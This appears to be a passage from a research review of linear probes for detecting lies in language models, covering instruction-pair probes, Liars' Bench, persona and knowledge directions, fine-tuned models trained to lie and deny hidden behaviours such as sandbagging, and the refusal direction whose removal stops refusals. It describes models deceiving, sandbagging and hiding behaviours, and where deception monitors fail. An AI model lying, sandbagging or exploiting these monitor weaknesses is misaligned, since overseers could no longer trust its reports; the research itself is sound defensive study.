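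Results from a second probe support this explanation. The team trained it on honest and deceptive replies to the role-play scenarios, which all tempt the character to lie, so temptation should not help it distinguish the two classes. This probe was slightly better than the instruction probe on the insider trading reports and worse on sandbagging, but much worse at telling deceptive replies from ordinary chat. The instruction probe may therefore raise few false alarms on ordinary chat partly because it is sensitive to the topic of deception. That sensitivity would be useful for finding conversations to inspect, but much less useful for deciding whether the model lied in them.

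### When the instruction and the lie come apart

If a model writes its own replies, how often does the label "received a deceptive instruction" agree with "told a lie"? Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for cases where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie and the two instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive]

Here *d*_honest and *d*_deceptive are the shares of replies that are lies after each instruction. Jayabahu measured them in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals in 11.8% of trials after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the deceptive one, so the label from the instruction matched the label from the reply in ½ (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the two labels were identical,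 and no amount of such data can distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for the instruction. The same problem affects other work that labels lies by the instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this for instructed lies but uses a judge model to label spontaneous ones.

The method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoids this problem by inserting the same fact after both instructions, but the label then doesn't indicate whether a reply is false. Jayabahu tried an extreme version in the game, inserting replies that never stated a value and so could not be lies. Probes still told the two instructions apart with an AUROC of at least 0.989, or 0.66 to 0.95 when both the game rounds and the instruction wordings were new. A high score on the training task is therefore no evidence that a probe detects lies.

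A better test keeps the deceptive instruction fixed and compares trials in which the model obeyed and lied with trials in which it told the truth anyway. Jayabahu trained each probe on four of five wordings of the instructions and tested it on the remaining one. Only two wordings produced enough lies and honest answers for the test, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. Two results from a game with one-letter answers are limited evidence, but the second probe nearly always gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

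Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar weakness in a Llama-3.3-70B probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill's pairs. They tested it on true answers from the ordinary assistant and false answers the model gave while playing flat-earthers and similar characters. The AUROC was 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. It fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. The probe also scored 0.170 on the brackets test, where the correct answer breaks the formatting instruction.

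In both tests, the correct answer disobeys the instruction. The results are what we would expect if the probe had learned that a reply is deceptive when it breaks its instruction, as every true fact after the dishonest instruction breaks it. But this can't be the only cause, because probes trained on plain facts also failed the brackets test.

The estimator may also contribute. Von Klinski and colleagues tested Zou's original version, which uses the word "untruthful" instead of "dishonest" and principal component analysis on the paired differences instead of logistic regression. It still scored 0.824 when both answers followed the character's prompt, though it did no better on the brackets test.

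It is also debatable whether a model that plays a flat-earther on request is deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict what the assistant would normally say, and because users see the same falsehood either way. If the model doesn't intend to deceive when it plays the role, a perfect detector of that intention would be marked wrong for not flagging these answers.

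### Two thousand probes

If the instruction defines the concept, its wording should matter. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters compared with the researcher's other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and scored every probe on 50 replies from each of three deception datasets. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%, with 23.6% unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

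Someone with a week to improve such a probe would do better to work on the instructions than to collect more facts. Natarajan and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that the probes detect intent rather than content, and that different kinds of deception need different probes.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from the variance. Both classes contain the same facts, so the facts cancel whatever their topic, and we would expect them to make little difference. One of the alternative training sets contained no facts, only the tokens that mark the structure of a chat. Noël found the same pattern for directions that represent being tested, which depended heavily on the framing and hardly at all on the tasks. The small effect of the facts is equally compatible with a probe that detects intent, the playing of a dishonest character, or the word "deceptive".

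The 70.6% figure also depends on which options the researchers included. If the effects of the instruction pairs had varied half as much, and nothing else had changed, their variance would have been a quarter as large and their share would have been 17.65 / (17.65 + 29.4), or about 38%. The team wrote 57 pairs: 34 express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, 16 target specific types of deception, and 7 are controls about harmless things such as joking or protecting privacy. A pair about joking should produce a poor deception probe, so including the controls would increase the variance due to instructions. Natarajan and colleagues do not say whether any of the 2,000 probes used the controls. The other choices had fewer options. For example, there were only three layers, and the catch rates of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that two layers can make a large difference on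 some measures.

The analysis also leaves out the model and the type of deception being tested. The default pair, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.983 on sandbagging in Llama but 0.518 in Gemma, though the two sandbagging tests may differ in other ways. In Gemma alone, its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. Treating the test dataset as another source of variance would almost certainly have reduced the share due to the instruction pair.

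The variance is in the probes' scores, so it doesn't measure how much their directions differ. All the probes are tested on the same replies, so the differences in score come from the probes and not from the model, as Jayabahu notes. Different instructions could produce different scores because the model represents several kinds of deception, or because some instructions introduce more confounds than others.

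### Sixteen types of deception

To test the second conclusion, Natarajan and colleagues used a taxonomy of deception from a 1991 book on human performance, edited by Druckman and Bjork. Its sixteen types are white lie, exaggeration, evasion, bluff, concealment, pretence, trick, impersonation, counterfeit, forgery, dishonesty under pressure, backstabbing, false alarm, hoax, partial truth and overt lie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a pair of instructions for each. Here are five of them, paraphrased:

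| Type | Honest instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | Be truthful even if the truth is a little unpleasant | Say something pleasant and untrue to spare feelings |
| Evasion | Give a direct answer | Deflect or change the subject without actually lying |
| Concealment | Be open about what your claims rest on | Hide how you know things, or leave out context |
| Dishonesty under pressure | Tell the truth even when it is inconvenient | Give the convenient answer even if it is wrong |
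| Overt lie | State the truth as given | State the opposite |

The team trained one probe per pair and tested them on ten datasets of replies from Gemma, some of them based on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | AUROC, default pair | AUROC, best of the sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
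| Repeating a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are inflated because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores on that dataset. When they used separate replies to choose one probe for all ten datasets, the average was 0.721, which is 0.032 higher than with the default instruction pair. The remaining 0.076 of the right-hand column's gain combines a real benefit from specialized probes with the luck of picking the highest of sixteen scores.

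Luck could have a considerable effect. The dataset of lies under pressure has about 84 honest and 125 deceptive replies. At that size, the AUROC of a useless probe typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04, and the best of sixteen independent useless probes would score about 0.57 on average. The actual sixteen probes are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Natarajan and colleagues also emphasize that at least one specialized probe beat the default on every dataset. With sixteen attempts per dataset, this would be likely even if the specialized probes were no better than the default on average.

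The largest gain was on lies under pressure, where the best probe came from the matching pair. Reversing the default probe would have raised its AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, so most of the improvement to 0.697 comes from ranking lies as more deceptive than truthful replies. In one example, the model has to choose between the truth and loyalty to Boeing, and the default probe flags the truthful reply. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe scores truthful replies as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. This fits the results of von Klinski and colleagues, where the probe also did badly when the correct answer was the disobedient one.

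The overt-lie pair also did much better than the default on this dataset, although it only contrasts stating the truth with stating its opposite and does not mention pressure. The default pair may therefore have failed because it captures too little about factual truth, rather than because lying under pressure is a separate kind of deception in the model.

Natarajan and colleagues also checked whether the matching probe is the best one for each type of deception. It ranked among the top three for only 8 of the 16 types. If it was competing with the other fifteen specialized probes, chance would put it there for about 3 types. Matching the instruction to the type of deception therefore does seem to help, though not reliably. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction pair may succeed because of wording unrelated to the type of deception.

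### How much the probes have in common

The sixteen probes also overlap a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the scores of every pair of probes across all the test replies and found clusters. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie correlate at 0.84 to 0.97. A second cluster of six, including concealment, overt lie and dishonesty under pressure, correlates at 0.52 to 0.90. Three more probes form a looser cluster, and the counterfeit probe belongs to none. The control probes form a separate cluster.

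The correlation between two probes' scores equals their weighted cosine on the same data, so the first six directions are nearly interchangeable on these replies, even though forging evidence and sparing someone's feelings are very different acts. However, part of this correlation could come from combining ten datasets. If two probes both score role-play high and factual answers low, their scores will correlate even if they classify different replies as lies within each dataset.

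In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether a probe transfers between two ways of getting a model to lie. One was a role-play set in a story where a false statement is true, and the other was a bluffing game where the model has to make the user believe something false. Nyoma used 24 facts and three small models from different families, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. To compare models with activations of different lengths, Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts through each model and described every activation by its cosine similarity to the activations from those prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a family and 0.821 across families.

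Nyoma concludes that the probe is not just detecting the wording of the prompt. The evidence supports this for the exact wording, but both formats present lying as a game and tell the model to say something false, so a probe that detects make-believe could also transfer between them. Prompt length is another possible confound. When Nyoma padded the honest role-play prompts to the length of the deceptive ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding. Steering Qwen with a direction for lying produced no plausible lies on the eight facts tested, and subtracting the direction did not restore truthful answers.

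Jayabahu's game provides another kind of evidence for shared structure, though its probes detect the secret bit, not the instruction. Jayabahu used fifteen different wordings to tell Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Separate probes for each wording, trained on the conversations with allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the conversations with rivals. A single probe trained under one wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. For one wording, the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on the conversations with allies. Newly trained probes can therefore vary widely even when one direction works for every wording, so the variance that Natarajan and colleagues found can't show that each type of deception needs its own direction.

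Such a direction is hard to find. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean data performed far worse when the kind of text changed. According to Jayabahu, a change of style alone reduced the probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and adding restyled examples to the training data made them nearly perfect again. In that case, the model's activations still contained the information, but the original training data had led the probes to rely on style.

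Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove such confounds by restricting a probe to a subset of the top 100 principal components of its training activations. They trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations from Goldowsky-Dill's role-play data, not from instruction pairs. They built the subset one component at a time, each time adding the one that most improved detection on labelled examples from another scenario, but learned the probe's weights from the role-play data alone. They stopped when no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001, which left 8 to 15 components on average, and tested the resulting probe on held-out examples.

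| AUROC of the probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the scenario itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A few components of the role-play data are enough to detect deception in quite different scenarios, so the scenarios share some structure. But using labels from the new scenario to choose those components is a form of training on that scenario, and a safety team would not have such labels for a kind of deception it had never caught. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe was no better than using all the activations, presumably because the probe relies most on features specific to role-play.

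The method in the second row of the table uses no labels from the new scenario. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play replies with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe the difference and judge whether that difference would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating it gave. This closed 78% of the gap to the label-based selection for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, where the probe remained a weak detector.

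## Deception defined by the lies a model tells

A behavioural definition labels each reply by what the model did rather than what it was told to do, so it needs a rule for what counts as a lie. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues provided one in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. The rule defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. It doesn't require an intention to mislead, which would be even harder to measure.

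### What it costs to label a lie

To find out what a model believes, researchers ask it the same question in several neutral wordings and keep only the questions it answers consistently. They then ask again under pressure and compare the answers. This takes several extra replies for every labelled one, and it only works for questions with a clear answer. Working out what the model asserted is easy if the reply is a letter from A to D, but a person or another language model has to judge free text.

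Liars' Bench has seven datasets. Five of them contain lies from ordinary models, and these are the numbers for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Replies | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | 5,432 | 3,045 |
| Insider trading | Its own conduct as a trader | 1,080 | 423 |
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human | 267 | 167 |
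| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous question | 2,134 | 134 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 2,139 | 139 |

In the two harm-pressure datasets, nothing in the prompt encourages lying. The model gets a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity in a setting where a correct answer could help someone cause harm, and it sometimes gives a false answer instead of refusing. These are the most natural lies in the table, and there are few of them. The other two datasets come from models that researchers trained to lie.

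Some of the labels are doubtful. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a language model to check the hazardous questions, and it flagged 30% as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer. Manual spot checks found a similar rate. In Llama's harm-pressure choice data, the checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies but only 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong official answer doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because the definition depends on what the model believes, not on what is true. But a model is less likely to firmly believe a wrong answer, so some of the replies labelled as lies may just be cases where its answer changed.

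The procedure also assumes that a belief measured in one conversation still holds in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tested this by telling Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless they presented convincing evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the claim much more easily. They conclude that being told it was Qwen probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case its claim was not a lie. The objection is weaker for the convincing game, which openly instructs the model to convince the user of something.

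Smith and colleagues also tried a question from an early version of the harm-pressure data on Gemma-3-27B. The prompt asked for a single letter, and Gemma often gave a wrong one, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter fits the definition of a lie, but a model that immediately admits it answered wrongly on purpose is hardly trying to deceive anyone.

Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the model must know, in the same conversation, that it is lying. They point out that this makes verification circular, because showing what a model believes while it says the opposite is already a form of lie detection. A verified test set can therefore only contain lies that some method can detect.

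### Lies with and without an instruction

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham compared behavioural labels with instruction labels in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (state something false) or to omit (leave out something relevant), and this instruction was the label. In the spontaneous set, the prompt only gave the model a reason to lie. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has injured a worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether each reply was honest. Luikham did not separately test what the model believed, so the labels depend on the assumption that it believed the fact in its prompt.

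Luikham computed the spontaneous and instructed directions from the tokens of the reply at layer 35, and their cosine similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. The similarity between random directions would typically be within about 0.011 of zero. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008. The instructed prompts have already specified whether to lie by that token, whereas honest and deceptive replies in the spontaneous set follow similar prompts, and which one the model will produce may not yet be determined. A probe at that token predicted spontaneous lies with an AUROC of only 0.604.

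Probes trained on spontaneous lies reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies) of 0.980 on instructed lies. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones. Part of this difference is due to the test sets, since probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored 1.000 for instructed lies and 0.934 for spontaneous ones. The transferred probes reached 98% and 96% of those scores, so transfer worked almost equally well in both directions.

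The difference between the two directions of transfer is much larger when the probe has to name the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed replies correctly classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous replies, but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, where chance was 33%. A probe trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified 94% of honest instructed replies, 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels discourage the probe from relying on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on the instruction as a confound, which fails on spontaneous lies because they have no instruction. A probe trained on spontaneous lies can't learn this shortcut.

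Steering favoured the instructed directions. These are the judge's average deception scores, from 0 to 100, when Luikham added directions from the last prompt token:

| Prompts | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instructed to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
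| Instructed to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction's advantage in adding deception was almost entirely in fabrication. Perhaps the instructed direction at the end of the prompt mostly represents the instruction, so adding it is like telling the model to make something up. The spontaneous fabrication direction was also based on less data, since the model rarely fabricated without an instruction.

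A person rated 120 of the replies and agreed with the judge in 85% of cases on whether a reply was a fabrication, and in 82% on whether it was an omission. The judge sometimes counted a reply as an omission for leaving out details the user didn't need, and sometimes missed omissions in replies that also contained fabrications. The omission direction therefore depends partly on how GPT-4.1 Mini classifies omissions. The study covers only one model, and nobody has checked whether the scenarios, which GPT-5 mini wrote, are realistic. Smith and colleagues argue that a model may interpret a scenario like this as an instruction to play a character who lies, in which case the lies are less spontaneous than the label suggests.

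### False denials of knowledge

The harm-pressure knowledge report gives an example of a behavioural label with a strong confound. The model reads a hazardous question and has to say only whether it knows the answer. It lies if it says no after showing that it knows the answer.

The benchmark's own probe, trained on instruction pairs and read at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, has an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it scores an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie about 88% of the time. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained five kinds of probe on other lies and read them at two depths, and every AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19. They conclude that the model's representation of a false denial is the inverse of its representation of a direct fabrication.

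The wording of the replies could explain at least part of this. In the Llama data, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Consider a rule that calls every denial a lie and ignores the activations. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule depends only on the share of lies it flags and the share of honest replies it flags:

AUROC = ½ (1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) = 0.916

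The opposite rule, which treats every denial as honest, would score 0.084. The benchmark's probe scores close to that, at 0.12, so it may be giving low deception scores to sentences like "I do not know". A new direction trained on this dataset would instead give denials high deception scores. About 90% of the lies and 7% of the honest replies are denials, so denial would have a weight of 0.83 in the difference of means, almost as much as lying. This would happen even if every behavioural label were correct, because the model lied mostly by denial.

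Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40 of Llama, and its AUROC rose to 0.936. But at the benchmark's usual threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

### Directions from honest and deceptive roles

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) proposed a way to find a deception direction without labelled lies. The model answers questions while playing honest and deceptive roles, and the persona direction is the difference of means between the deceptive roles and the honest ones. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this direction for Llama-3.3-70B with eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. Each role answered 30 questions under five versions of its instructions, and a judge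 model removed replies that didn't clearly play the role.

At layer 40, this persona direction had an AUROC of only 0.593 on the knowledge report. The deceptive characters behind it lie by controlling what they disclose, and none falsely claims ignorance. The researchers therefore added four roles that deny knowledge they have, along with six honest counterparts, and the extended direction reached an AUROC of 0.912.

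Most of the improvement seems to come from detecting denials. A direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies at the usual threshold, but also 95% of the honest denials. It flagged almost none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

To put the extended persona direction's AUROC of 0.912 in context, the researchers scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions. They call the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs the random band. For the whole knowledge report at layer 40, the band reaches 0.926, so the extended persona direction is inside it. Denials and claims of knowledge presumably differ so much in their activations that an arbitrary direction can separate them well, though it is just as likely to rank them the wrong way round because its sign is random. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a standard for a single direction on a dataset like this.

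### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

Al Zami and colleagues then removed the differences in wording by keeping only the replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The tokens of these replies are identical, so any difference in their activations must come from the context, which includes the question.

For this test, the researchers also built a knowledge direction. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions whose answers a large model certainly knows and 60 whose answers nobody can know, such as unrecorded details about real places. After every question, they inserted a reply in which the model denies knowing the answer, using the same two wordings throughout. The knowledge direction is the difference of means between the known and the unknowable questions, so the effect of the denial's wording cancels out.

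These are the AUROCs at each model's middle layer. The last column gives the upper edge of the random band, which a direction has to exceed:

| Model | Lies | Honest denials | Instruction-pair probe | Original persona direction | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 112 | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 | 729 | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
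| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 | 128 | 0.543 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 85 | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma replies share only their opening sentence, and there are too few lies to conclude much. Neither persona direction beats the random band in Llama or Qwen, although the original one does in Mistral. The knowledge direction beats the band clearly in Llama and Mistral, narrowly in Qwen, and not in Gemma. On a slightly wider set of Gemma's denials, the knowledge direction has an AUROC of 0.378, which is worse than chance. Even in Llama, it is not significantly better than the ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer.

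The test compares the same reply after different questions. A denial is false if the model can answer the question and honest if it can't, so the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, topic or phrasing. The questions used for the knowledge direction have the same weakness, since a classifier given only their text could distinguish known from unknowable ones 95% of the time. In a second set with matched pairs of questions, the figure was still 86%. Unknowable questions also differ from questions that have an answer this particular model hasn't learned.

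Among identical denials, a denial is false exactly when the model knows the answer, so even a perfect result on this test would show only that a direction detects knowledge, not that it detects lying. The remaining honest replies can be used to distinguish the two, because in those the model knows the answer and says so. On the full dataset, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.865, which fell to 0.349 after the researchers removed the part of it that responds to the wording of a denial. We would expect a pure knowledge detector to do poorly on the full dataset, since it can't separate a false denial from an honest claim to know.

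Adding the knowledge direction to the extended persona direction should help with this. Suppose denying knowledge and having it each add 1 to the score. A false denial then scores 2, while an honest denial or an honest claim to know scores 1. In Llama, the combined detector reached 0.787 on the identical sentences, compared with 0.721 for the extended persona direction alone. On the whole dataset, adding the knowledge direction made no real difference (0.909 against 0.912), because honest denials are rare there.

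A small steering run also gives a little evidence that Llama uses the knowledge direction. On the hazardous questions without pressure, subtracting the direction raised the share of denials from 5% to 70%, although the model still gave the answers when asked for them. Random directions of the same size raised the share by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the knowledge direction had no usable effect, and Al Zami and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

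### Other lies and other models

The extended persona direction detects lies in general better than false denials. Its AUROC averaged 0.899 across the five Llama datasets, compared with 0.778 for the instruction-pair probe at the same layer. Directions built from 35 randomly chosen roles, grouped in the same way, rarely exceeded 0.814, so the choice of honest and deceptive roles matters. Adding the ten extra roles raised the average by 0.101, but adding random roles to a random persona direction produced a gain that large about one time in six.

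The extended direction also did well in Gemma, with an average of 0.900, but failed in Qwen, with 0.441. This may have been because Qwen rarely stayed in character. The judge found only 28% of its replies fully in role. The researchers raised that share to 69% by moving the role into the user's message and telling Qwen not to break character. The direction still transferred worse than probes trained on a single dataset, and nobody has explained why.

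None of these detectors would make a dependable monitor yet. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies in any model.

### Training on text the model did not write

Instruction-pair probes are usually trained on inserted statements (off-policy text), but a monitor has to classify replies that the model wrote itself. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, which Al Zami and colleagues cite as evidence that probes perform worse when trained on text the model did not generate. Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours, and AUROC fell most for deception when the domain of the text changed.

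Al Zami and colleagues also compared a probe trained on instruction pairs with one trained on 3,285 of Llama's replies, about half of them lies, with labels based on the model's beliefs. The probe trained on replies had an average AUROC of 0.878 on the five Liars' Bench datasets, 0.100 higher than the other probe. In Gemma, the same change in training data raised the average from 0.783 to 0.858 at the middle layer, but only from 0.761 to 0.770 a few layers later. On-policy training therefore seems to help, but the two training sets also differ in their prompts and labelling methods, so we can't attribute the whole gain to who wrote the text.

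On Llama's identical denials, the probe trained on the model's own lies had an AUROC of 0.686, which is within the random band and below the instruction-pair probe's 0.779. On-policy training makes the training text resemble the text a monitor will read, but it doesn't balance the other differences between lies and honest replies.

Training probes on more kinds of lies has had mixed results. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration from the DolusChat dataset, separately and together. The best type to train on depended on the test dataset and the layer, and the mixture was never best. But every training set had 1,000 examples, so the mixture contained about a third as many of each type. In contrast, Al Zami and colleagues found that Llama probes trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.732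 for probes trained on a single dataset.

### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also make a model lie by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. They call a model with a deliberately added flaw a model organism. The two types in Liars' Bench are Gender-Secret models, which behave as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it, and Soft-Trigger models, which answer falsely when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

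This produces many lies, but it is less certain that the model believes they are false. A model might learn to produce the denial as a reflex, without representing it as false. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, so a detector that misses such replies may be working correctly.

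Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. To test the models trained to believe that the user is a particular gender, they wrote new tasks in which the user's gender matters but nobody asks about it. One task is to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where "I went" is *je suis allée* for a woman and *je suis allé* for a man. The Liars' Bench model trained to believe that the user is male assumed a male user in 49% of these tasks. An earlier model trained to believe that the user is female assumed a male user in 23%. A model can sensibly complete some of the tasks without using gender, so even a firm belief need not show up in 100% of them, but assuming the opposite gender is hard to reconcile with a firm belief.

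Many model organisms are fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B, which is also unreliable when asked about itself. Before any fine-tuning of this kind, it falsely answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden goals and similar matters, including whether it had a hidden objective. A fine-tuned version's confession to a hidden objective is therefore weak evidence of what that version believes.

Al Zami and colleagues tested their knowledge direction on the Gender-Secret models. As a control, they ran the same conversations through the original model, which has no secret. If its activations also separate the lies from the honest replies, the difference is visible in the text, and the separation is not evidence about the fine-tuned model's beliefs. In Llama's Gender-Secret model, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861, just above the random band's edge of 0.824, compared with 0.629 in the original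 model. In Mistral's version, it scored 0.440, well below the band's edge of 0.765. The Soft-Trigger models of Llama and Mistral failed the control because the original model could separate the classes using the trigger phrase.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Each has a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing at mathematics, and denies it when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the reasoning clearly showed that the model believed otherwise. Their gender models also did better on the new tasks, using the intended gender in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

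They then compared these trained lies with lies that the same base models told when prompted to. The balanced accuracy of an instruction-pair probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. The accuracy of their own probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so part of the drop came from the threshold and not the ranking.

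Fine-tuning is not the only reason for the drop. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50 when an ordinary model had the gender secret in its prompt instead, so the probe doesn't work for this kind of lie whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its poor performance on the fine-tuned one.

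While replicating the original instruction-pair probe, Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the released code that affects its reported catch rates. The code set the threshold on the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the catch rate in the role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on a threshold.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours it, because Cooney and colleagues had removed every lie that the reasoning did not reveal. Lies would be harder for it to detect if the lying model did not write down what it believes.

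## Refusal defined by the request or by the reply

A refusal is much easier to label than a lie, because nobody has to work out what the model believed. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". However, they found the direction for refusal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than requests the model refused with requests it answered.

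### Harmful requests minus harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from four public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks for an assistant. They recorded activations at the tokens that a chat model's template adds after the user's text, some of which mark the start of the assistant's turn, and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not generated any of its reply.

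This gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and template token. The team chose among the candidates by their effect on the model's replies. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful ones, and neither was supposed to change much else. They found such a direction in each of 13 chat models.

The replies therefore help to select the direction, but the labels depend only on the requests. A harmful request is a positive example even if the model answers it, and a harmless request is a negative example even if the model refuses it. The name "refusal direction", however, describes the reply. Selecting by behaviour ensures that the direction contains something that affects refusals, but it doesn't remove the other differences between the two sets of requests, most obviously harmfulness.

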